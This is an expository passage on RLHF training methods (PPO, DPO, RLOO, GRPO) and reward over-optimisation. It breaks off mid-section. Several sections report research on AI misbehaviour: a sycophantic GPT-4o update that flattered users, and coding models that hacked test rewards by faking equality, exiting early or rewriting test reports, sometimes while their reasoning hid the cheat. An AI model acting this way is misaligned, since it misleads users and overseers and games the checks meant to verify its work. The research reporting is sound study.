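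The researchers tested whether the fresh data helped by training two policies on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only conversations with the initial model, and the other used an even mixture from three stages of the project. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. They also preferred the responses of Anthropic's final assistant to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this may not hold for real tasks.

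Harmlessness was harder to teach. An early version recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this to their data, in which crowdworkers had always picked the worse reply and continued from it. The reward model had learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few thoughtful responses to harmful requests, so refusing or deflecting was an easy way to score well. Using more prompts that asked for help partly fixed the problem.

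Anthropic's next method, described in *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model. It started with a model that had learned helpfulness from people through the same process as before. A language model then compared pairs of answers according to a short list of written principles, and its choices were used to train the reward model for harmlessness. People still judged helpfulness, and the policy still learned from a reward model.

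### ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Sparrow

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a technical paper. In its announcement, the company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. It said it had used PPO to fine-tune the model against the reward model and had repeated the process several times. It did not publish the settings or any test of how much PPO contributed.

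In the summer of 2023, Meta's *Llama 2* called PPO "the standard in RLHF literature". But Meta used a simpler method, *rejection sampling*, for most of its chat model's development. The model generates several answers to each prompt, then learns to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. This method needs no critic, but it makes no direct use of the rejected answers, whereas PPO lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages.

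Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. It used only rejection sampling until the fourth, then applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. PPO samples each batch from a policy just updated on the previous batch, while rejection sampling collects a whole dataset from one fixed policy. Meta noted that frequent rounds of rejection sampling reduced this difference.

Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were trained on the best ones. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it was trained only on answers from the second. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed this. *Llama 2* compares this with AlphaStar, which also kept past versions in its training.

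Meta used about 1.4 million human comparisons, far more than the earlier projects, and collected new ones every week so that the reward models would stay accurate as the policy changed. Like Anthropic, Meta found that helpfulness and safety can conflict, so it trained a separate reward model for each.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that could search Google and use the results as evidence. DeepMind trained it with A2C, which PPO had beaten on Atari games, so PPO was common but not essential. None of these projects compared the two algorithms on the same assistant, so PPO's popularity is weak evidence that it was the best choice.

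### Memory

Researchers outside the large companies found PPO difficult to run on language models, first because of the memory it required. The weights of a network with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training the network also requires storing gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages, which brings the total to about 112 gigabytes. Running PPO with two networks in training and two frozen therefore takes around 250 gigabytes, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation.

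Huang and colleagues used eight H100 graphics processors and divided the gradients and optimiser data among them, but each processor still held the weights of every network. For their largest models, with 6.9 billion parameters, these weights needed about 56 of each processor's 80 gigabytes, and they had to move the reward and reference models to the computer's ordinary memory.

### Details that can spoil a run

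Some of the 25 details look trivial but can ruin training. One is dropout, which randomly switches off units. If it stays on, the same policy gives a token a different probability each time, so the probability ratio is no longer 1 at the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned it off.

Programs often pad short answers to a fixed length with the same marker that ends a text, and then exclude all padding from training. As a result, the model never learns to produce the marker and end its answers. This causes more trouble in the PPO stage, because the reward model was trained to score answers only at their end marker, so its scores for answers without one are meaningless. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding symbol and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not end within 53 tokens.

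Huang and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model, as OpenAI had, but a reward model is trained to judge only complete answers. In one of their examples, its output was about −4.5 after two tokens and 0.65 at the end of the summary. A critic that starts with such predictions is about five points too low early in the summary, so early tokens get a large positive advantage whether or not they were good. Whitening removes much of this error if it is similar across the batch, and the critic has to learn to correct the rest.

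Zheng and colleagues found that starting the critic from the imitation-trained language model gave similar results to starting it from the reward model. They recommend training the critic for a while before the policy begins to learn, which made the early part of the run more stable. The policy's starting point mattered much more. When they skipped the imitation stage and applied PPO directly to a pretrained model, the model's language deteriorated badly. Anthropic managed without human-written answers, but it had already used context distillation to teach its models how to hold a conversation.

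The scale of the rewards also needs attention, because preference data leaves their average level open. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. Zheng and colleagues went further and standardised each score:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma},\ -\delta,\ \delta\right)$$

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and δ = 0.3, a score of 1.2 is normalised to 0.7 and then clipped to 0.3. A score of 3 is also clipped to 0.3, so this narrow range prevents extreme rewards but removes the difference between a good answer and an excellent one. Zheng and colleagues recommend a wider range combined with other constraints.

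A related technique, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation in each minibatch, can affect the style of the answers. Huang and colleagues compared training with and without it and found that it led to shorter summaries, which the judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, chose less often. Summaries of equal length did about equally well with either version, so the gap in the judge's choices came mainly from length.

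### Collapse and its warning signs

Training could fail even without programming errors. When Zheng and colleagues used plain PPO, the reward kept rising and the training losses settled, but people and GPT-4 judged the answers to be getting worse. This was a severe case of over-optimisation, in which the policy had learned a few patterns that the reward model overrated and used them everywhere.

Since neither the reward nor the losses revealed the problem, the researchers looked for measurements that did. Three changed markedly as the policy collapsed:

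- The KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply.
- Answers became longer.
- *Perplexity* fell. This measures how unpredictable the policy finds its own text, so a low value means that it has become very sure of what to write.

They then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread | Collapse as before |
| Standardising and clipping rewards | More stable, but signs of collapse in longer runs |
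| KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Entropy bonus | Lasting stability, but only with very exact settings |
| Different clipping ranges for the probability ratio | Little difference |

The first result differs from the robot experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, where rescaling rewards was one of the additions that helped PPO. The last result agrees with their view that clipping contributes less than its reputation suggests. Clipping only limits individual updates, whereas the KL penalty limits the total drift. The entropy bonus also worked, but changing one of its limits by 10% made training fail.

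Zheng and colleagues found the KL penalty critical, while Anthropic had thought it might be unnecessary. Model size may explain the difference. Anthropic's largest reward models had 52 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Zheng and colleagues. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were harder to exploit and that smaller policies were generally less stable. A team with a weaker reward model has more reason to keep its policy close to the reference model.

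The researchers combined the most useful changes into PPO-max, which standardises and clips the rewards, adds the KL penalty, trains the critic in advance and mixes in pretraining data. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On harmful English prompts, people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the imitation-trained model 62% of the time and the reverse 5% of the time, with ties making up the rest. On requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. The PPO-max model still lost to ChatGPT on harmful prompts more often than it won, but in English its share of losses fell from 45% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues aimed for stability rather than the best possible answers, so the results do not show how good a carefully tuned PPO could be.

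The reproduction by Huang and colleagues was more encouraging. They trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each, using one learning rate throughout without tuning it. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best of the largest models beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The PPO models also outperformed those trained by imitation at every summary length, so length alone does not explain their advantage.

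Two of their four runs with 1 billion parameters collapsed. The KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the policies began to run words together without spaces. These runs still succeeded on PPO's objective, with higher reward even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. The reward models probably caused the collapse. At this size, they matched GPT-3.5's choices on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, while the two larger sizes matched on 73% and 77%. GPT-3.5 also judged the finished summaries, so the two measurements are not independent.

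## When the policy exploits the reward

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgment, much as Dota 2's shaped reward was a proxy for winning. At first, a higher proxy score usually means a better policy. With more training, the policy may learn behaviour that scores well without being good, and a stronger optimiser may find it sooner. The remedy depends on whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault. A faulty reward gives its highest score to behaviour people don't want, so better optimisation makes the result worse. When the optimiser is at fault, the reward favours the right behaviour but training does not reach it.

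### Early cases

GPT-2 learned to copy its summaries from the source text because the reward was flawed. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a safe way to score well. Labellers also preferred the source's first three sentences to human summaries, 97% and 89% of the time. The instructions don't explain that preference, but the researchers suspected that labellers took a shortcut by checking mainly for copying, which would explain it. A second model, trained on human summaries before PPO, copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences, and it lost to the copying model 80% and 74% of the time. PPO optimised the reward it was given, and a more accurate reward model would only have learned the labellers'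 shortcut more precisely.

A programming error in the same project had a worse result. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce gibberish, because the KL penalty turns into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. But the error also reversed the penalty's own sign, so that term still kept the text natural. In effect, PPO maximised

$$-r(x,y) - \beta\left[\log\pi(y|x) - \log\rho(y|x)\right]$$

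and looked for the worst-rated text that was still fluent. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers can stop a Toyota production line.

In OpenAI Five, the gap between the reward and the goal of winning made an improvement hard to find. Setting the 128 leftover parameters to zero raised the win rate to about 55% but left the shaped reward about the same, which Berner and colleagues believe is why training never found the change. Winning was only a small part of the reward. Once the enemy's reward is subtracted, a 55% win rate adds 5 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.5 to each hero's average reward, about half the value of a third-tier tower destroyed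 after 30 minutes. Slightly lower rewards elsewhere could cancel that. The optimiser may also be part of the reason, since so small a difference is hard to detect in noisy data.

The Dota team could at least discover the mismatch by counting wins. With text, every check of the true goal requires people.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

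They used two optimisers: PPO without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling still moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. The researchers fitted curves to the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The peaks and the points of no gain follow from their formulas:

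| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the decline (this β is not the KL coefficient). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers also mostly used default PPO settings, so other settings might give a different curve.

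Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For PPO, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α hardly changed. If α is 0.5 and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.20 to 0.15, the peak moves from 20 nats to 106, and the gain there rises from 0.90 to 1.55. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons brought none of the benefit of having four times as many.

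A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

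### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals the gold score X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise. Each extra proxy point then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of gold. With equal variances that is half a point, which is disappointing but still positive. For the gold score to fall, the error must grow in the kind of text toward which the policy moves. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues had seen such overlong answers in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up.

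This also explains why Anthropic and Meta kept collecting judgments of their newest models' answers. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the formula for PPO becomes

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

so retraining adds βd log k to the gold score. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k, since the formula does not hold over very short distances.

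The experiment does not measure errors that arise when labels differ from what people want, which was the problem with the copied summaries. The gold judge's comparisons were correct by definition, so the curves measure only how far a reward model differs from its labels.

### What the KL penalty can promise

The KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimisation, did not measurably improve quality in this experiment. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score but the same gold score as runs without one. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same gold-score curve, as ending the run early would have done. Stopping earlier can still prevent a collapse, so the result is compatible with the penalty stabilising Zheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may depend on the settings.

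Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the penalty a different purpose. Without it, the best possible policy always writes the single text with the highest reward. They call this *distribution collapse*, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is the one given earlier for GPT-2:

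$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the reference model, β is again the KL coefficient and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the weight of the evidence.

Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the training objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi_0) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

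The last term does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the one closest to π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian updates.

Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit in separating the choice of target from the choice of how to reach it. The reward, the reference model and β define the target policy π\*, and the optimiser moves the policy towards it. Copied summaries are a fault in the target. The GPT-2 policies that were still well short of the best policy after two million outputs show a fault in the optimisation.

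The target keeps some of the reference model's variety, since it gives no text a probability of zero unless the reference model does. It does not protect against a wrong reward, because it treats the reward's errors as evidence too. If the reward model overrates one answer by 0.2, the target at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 raises that answer's odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theory also gives little guidance on settings, and it does not explain why Anthropic's reward grew with the square root of the KL divergence.

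Korbak and colleagues credit the success of RLHF to the KL term rather than to reward maximisation. Gao and colleagues' results count against that, because the gold score in their PPO runs improved before it fell, even without a KL penalty.

Even a very small KL divergence does not guarantee safety. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards with *heavy tails*, in which extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one output in a million earns a reward of 1,000 by mistake. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, but is otherwise unchanged, gains about one point of average reward with a divergence of less than 0.01 nats, and is no more useful. If the probability of so large an error were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as with a light-tailed distribution, the same gain would require a divergence of about 1 nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that with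 heavy tails, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. With light tails and errors independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

Current reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13 nats and reward by about 0.02 points. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the reward model's errors are independent of quality, and the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment also suggest that the errors are not.

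### Changing one part at a time

The same experiment compares optimisers under a fixed reward. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. PPO had a larger gap between the scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. Both methods eventually made the answers worse, which suggests that the reward was the main cause of the decline.

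*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation even in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The curve Gao and colleagues used for PPO also fits these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

*AgentArk* (2026) compared PPO with the critic-free GRPO using the same frozen reward models. PPO scored higher in six of eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.67 percentage points. The choice of optimiser made little difference, at least on these question-answering and mathematics tests.

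Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, instead kept the optimiser fixed, using a policy-gradient method without a critic, and varied the reward for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A separate reward model again served as the truth. One training reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them nearly equal scores. It improved the policy much more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but separated their scores more clearly. In the first few passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward.

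A policy gradient depends on differences in reward between the answers the policy is likely to write. If those answers all score about the same, the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this minimum time by ten. The proof assumes exact gradients, but the experiments used gradients estimated from samples.

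So a perfectly accurate reward can still make the optimiser look weak. Accuracy matters more later in training, as runs on inaccurate proxy rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse. The best reward model also differed between policies, which limits how useful a general ranking of reward models is to a developer.

When the reward has a loophole, changes to the optimiser can still delay its exploitation. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs that exploited a shortcut than in clean runs. They restricted the gradient to directions found in clean training, which delayed use of the shortcut in mathematical reasoning tasks, although the shortcut remained the best way to earn the reward.

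### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

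Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Offline test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It completed the rollout on 25 April, saw by the 27th that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on the 28th.

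User approval in the trial was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing as the ratings, whether an answer pleased the user. The GPT-2 researchers had a similar problem because the same labellers trained and evaluated their summariser.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, did not name the optimiser, and published no experiment that removed the changes one by one. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that earlier studies often leave open whether the learned reward, the optimiser or their interaction increases sycophancy during training. It proposes a correction that prevents any increase in agreement with the user's stance while keeping the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce.

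### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

Verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, also have loopholes. Exploiting such loopholes is called *reward hacking*. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly in unrelated evaluations.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with public models and code in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters with a variant of GRPO on coding tasks that had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to everything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes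 in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat in most runs. In another version, the models had learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

Misalignment did spread more widely, but unevenly across evaluations and models. The two 7-billion-parameter Olmo runs trained on the documents averaged 12.8% and 10.0% misaligned answers over six evaluations, mostly because of one evaluation, Frame Colleague, where the rates were 65% and 39%. The researchers also ran the same training with the loopholes closed, which changes what earns a reward but not the optimiser. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was significantly more misaligned with the loopholes open. The difference was less clear for the 7-billion-parameter model, because its comparison run had also drifted toward misalignment.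 The documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so the reward was not the only cause.

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, the model wrote openly about the cheat and was more misaligned in the other evaluations. This may be because the penalty applies to every token, so a long passage about cheating, which the reference model would rarely write, incurs a larger total penalty than the few unusual tokens of the cheat itself. If so, a penalty meant to keep the policy close to normal text could make reward hacking harder to detect from the model's reasoning.

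*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) also found that misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs that never learned to cheat. It then tested *inoculation prompts*, which present the cheat as acceptable behaviour during training. Models trained with these prompts still cheated, but their misalignment scores were about as low as those of models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to instil the same idea beforehand with synthetic documents. The model then expressed the belief that cheating was compatible with being aligned, even under adversarial questioning, but the misalignment still spread.

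## Methods that drop the critic or the reinforcement learning, 2023 to 2024

PPO on language models needs four large networks and a lot of tuning. That complexity suits a game such as Dota 2, where a player makes 20,000 decisions and an opponent responds to them. A language model writing a chat answer gets no response between tokens, and the reward model usually scores only the finished text. In 2023 and 2024, several groups argued that writing an answer is closer to making a single decision, and that a simpler method should be enough.

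Two of the new methods, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drop the critic but still generate answers and score them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also drops the reward model and trains the policy on human comparisons by supervised learning, without generating answers.

| Method | Networks | Networks that learn in this stage | Answers it trains on |
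|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic, reward model, reference model | 2 | new ones from the current policy |
| RLOO and GRPO | policy, reward model, reference model | 1 | several new ones per prompt |
| DPO | policy, reference model | 1 | a fixed set of compared pairs |

### DPO: a loss without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known formula for the best policy π\* under a KL penalty, in which Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula does not give a usable policy directly. But solving it for the reward, with ρ as the reference model, gives

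$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its own probabilities determine that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant does no harm, because Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences in reward, and the Z(x) terms of two answers to the same prompt cancel. Putting the result into the usual loss for a reward model gives a loss for the policy itself:

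$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the answer that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy gives the winner twice the reference model's probability and the loser half of it. The log-ratios differ by 1.39, so the implied probability that people choose the winner is σ(0.139) = 0.53. For that probability to reach 0.73, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's would have to be 22,000 times what it is under the reference model. Spread over two answers of 100 tokens each, that is a change of only about 5% per token.

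The gradient raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. Its size is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, GPT-2 continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier itself. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO fell short in this test because it optimised that objective less well. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the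 two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The dialogue experiment lacked a proper PPO comparison because the public PPO model that the researchers tried did no better than a base model that had not been trained for chat.

### What DPO gives up

During PPO training, the policy keeps generating new answers, and each one receives a score and a KL penalty. DPO's loss uses only the answers in its dataset, which often come from a different model, so it gives no direct information about any other answers the policy has begun to generate.

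Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate the risk with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. In the data's only comparison, the first answer is preferred to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always writes the first. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite for the policy that writes the third answer.

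But this example depends on the reference model giving the third answer a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model could fit the single comparison perfectly and still overrate the third answer, and PPO would then favour it too. In practice, PPO has an advantage because it samples answers from the policy itself, so the KL penalty also acts on answers outside the data. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such answers improbable, although its reward model had made similar mistakes.

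### REINFORCE and RLOO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept training on fresh answers from the model. They tested which parts of PPO were still useful by removing them one at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

Ahmadian and colleagues found that the critic's predictions did more harm than good. Rewards rose steadily as λ increased and were highest at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average across all their models and datasets, and training went slightly better without it. They attribute this to starting from a fine-tuned language model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the destructive updates that PPO is designed to prevent are rare.

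That evidence applies to training on fresh data, where a few small updates rarely move a probability ratio past the clipping boundary. When a language model trains on old or repeated answers, clipping takes effect more often, as it did in OpenAI Five's asynchronous training.

The proposed replacement is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Williams published in 1992. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the complete answer as one action, with one reward R that includes the KL penalty. A simple version subtracts the running average of all rewards so far. RLOO has a better baseline, which it gets by writing k answers to each prompt and comparing each with the average of the others:

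$$g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(x,y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)$$

The rewards of the other answers are used to estimate the policy's expected reward on this prompt, which the critic estimates in PPO. Leaving out the reward of the answer being scored keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

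The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to the reference answers in the datasets. The summaries came from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
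| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest test of whether an answer can be treated as one action. They differ by 0.3 to 3 points, so computing a separate advantage for each token brought no benefit here. Comparing several answers to the same prompt helped much more. RLOO also beat a method similar to Llama 2's rejection sampling, which imitates only the best of the k answers, in every comparison with equal k.

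PPO's scores are harder to trust. Its Llama dialogue answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. A model that gives such short answers does not represent PPO well, and Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4 can favour longer summaries than people do. Huang and colleagues' PPO summaries, from a model of the same size, had beaten human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 judged those summaries, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a well-tuned PPO may have been about as good as RLOO.

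### GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on a language model for mathematics, introduced GRPO, which drops the critic for two reasons. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train it to estimate the value of each token when only the last one receives a score.

GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question, with rewards R₁ to R_G, and maximises the average of J_i over the group, where

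$$J_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ u_{i,t}\hat A_i\right) - \beta\,D_{i,t}}{|y_i|}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and r and u are PPO's probability ratio and its clipped version. All tokens in an answer share one advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective instead of part of the reward. For each token it is

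$$D = \frac{\rho}{\pi} - \log\frac{\rho}{\pi} - 1$$

which is never negative and equals the KL divergence on average.

Suppose four answers to a question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1:

| Answer | Reward | RLOO baseline | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |

For GRPO, the mean and standard deviation are each 0.5. Both methods make the first and last answers more probable and the middle two less probable. If all four rewards were equal, the model would learn nothing from the question under either method.

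For a group of k answers, RLOO's advantage is always k/(k − 1) times the distance from the group mean, so the main difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If only one of 64 answers is correct, its advantage is 1 under RLOO but 7.9 under GRPO, so GRPO gives rare successes much more weight. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 give advantages of ±1 under GRPO but only ±0.013 under RLOO. GRPO's scaling helps when a reward model separates good answers from bad ones too faintly, the problem Razin and colleagues identified, but it magnifies noise just as much.

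GRPO also averages its objective over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a 400-token answer gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. A long wrong answer therefore gets a milder penalty per token than a short one.

DeepSeek trained on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. These gains compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show that GRPO is better than PPO. The clipping had no effect because the policy took only one update after each round of sampling. GRPO later became best known for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards.

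### DPO and PPO on the same tasks

Xu and colleagues suspected that DPO had been winning academic comparisons because researchers ran PPO badly. On introductory programming problems, PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced the share solved by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%. Iterative DPO, which generates new answers in each round and labels them before training, solved 34.2%, more than the first PPO configuration but less than the three improved ones.

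With the tuned settings, PPO did better on nearly everything:

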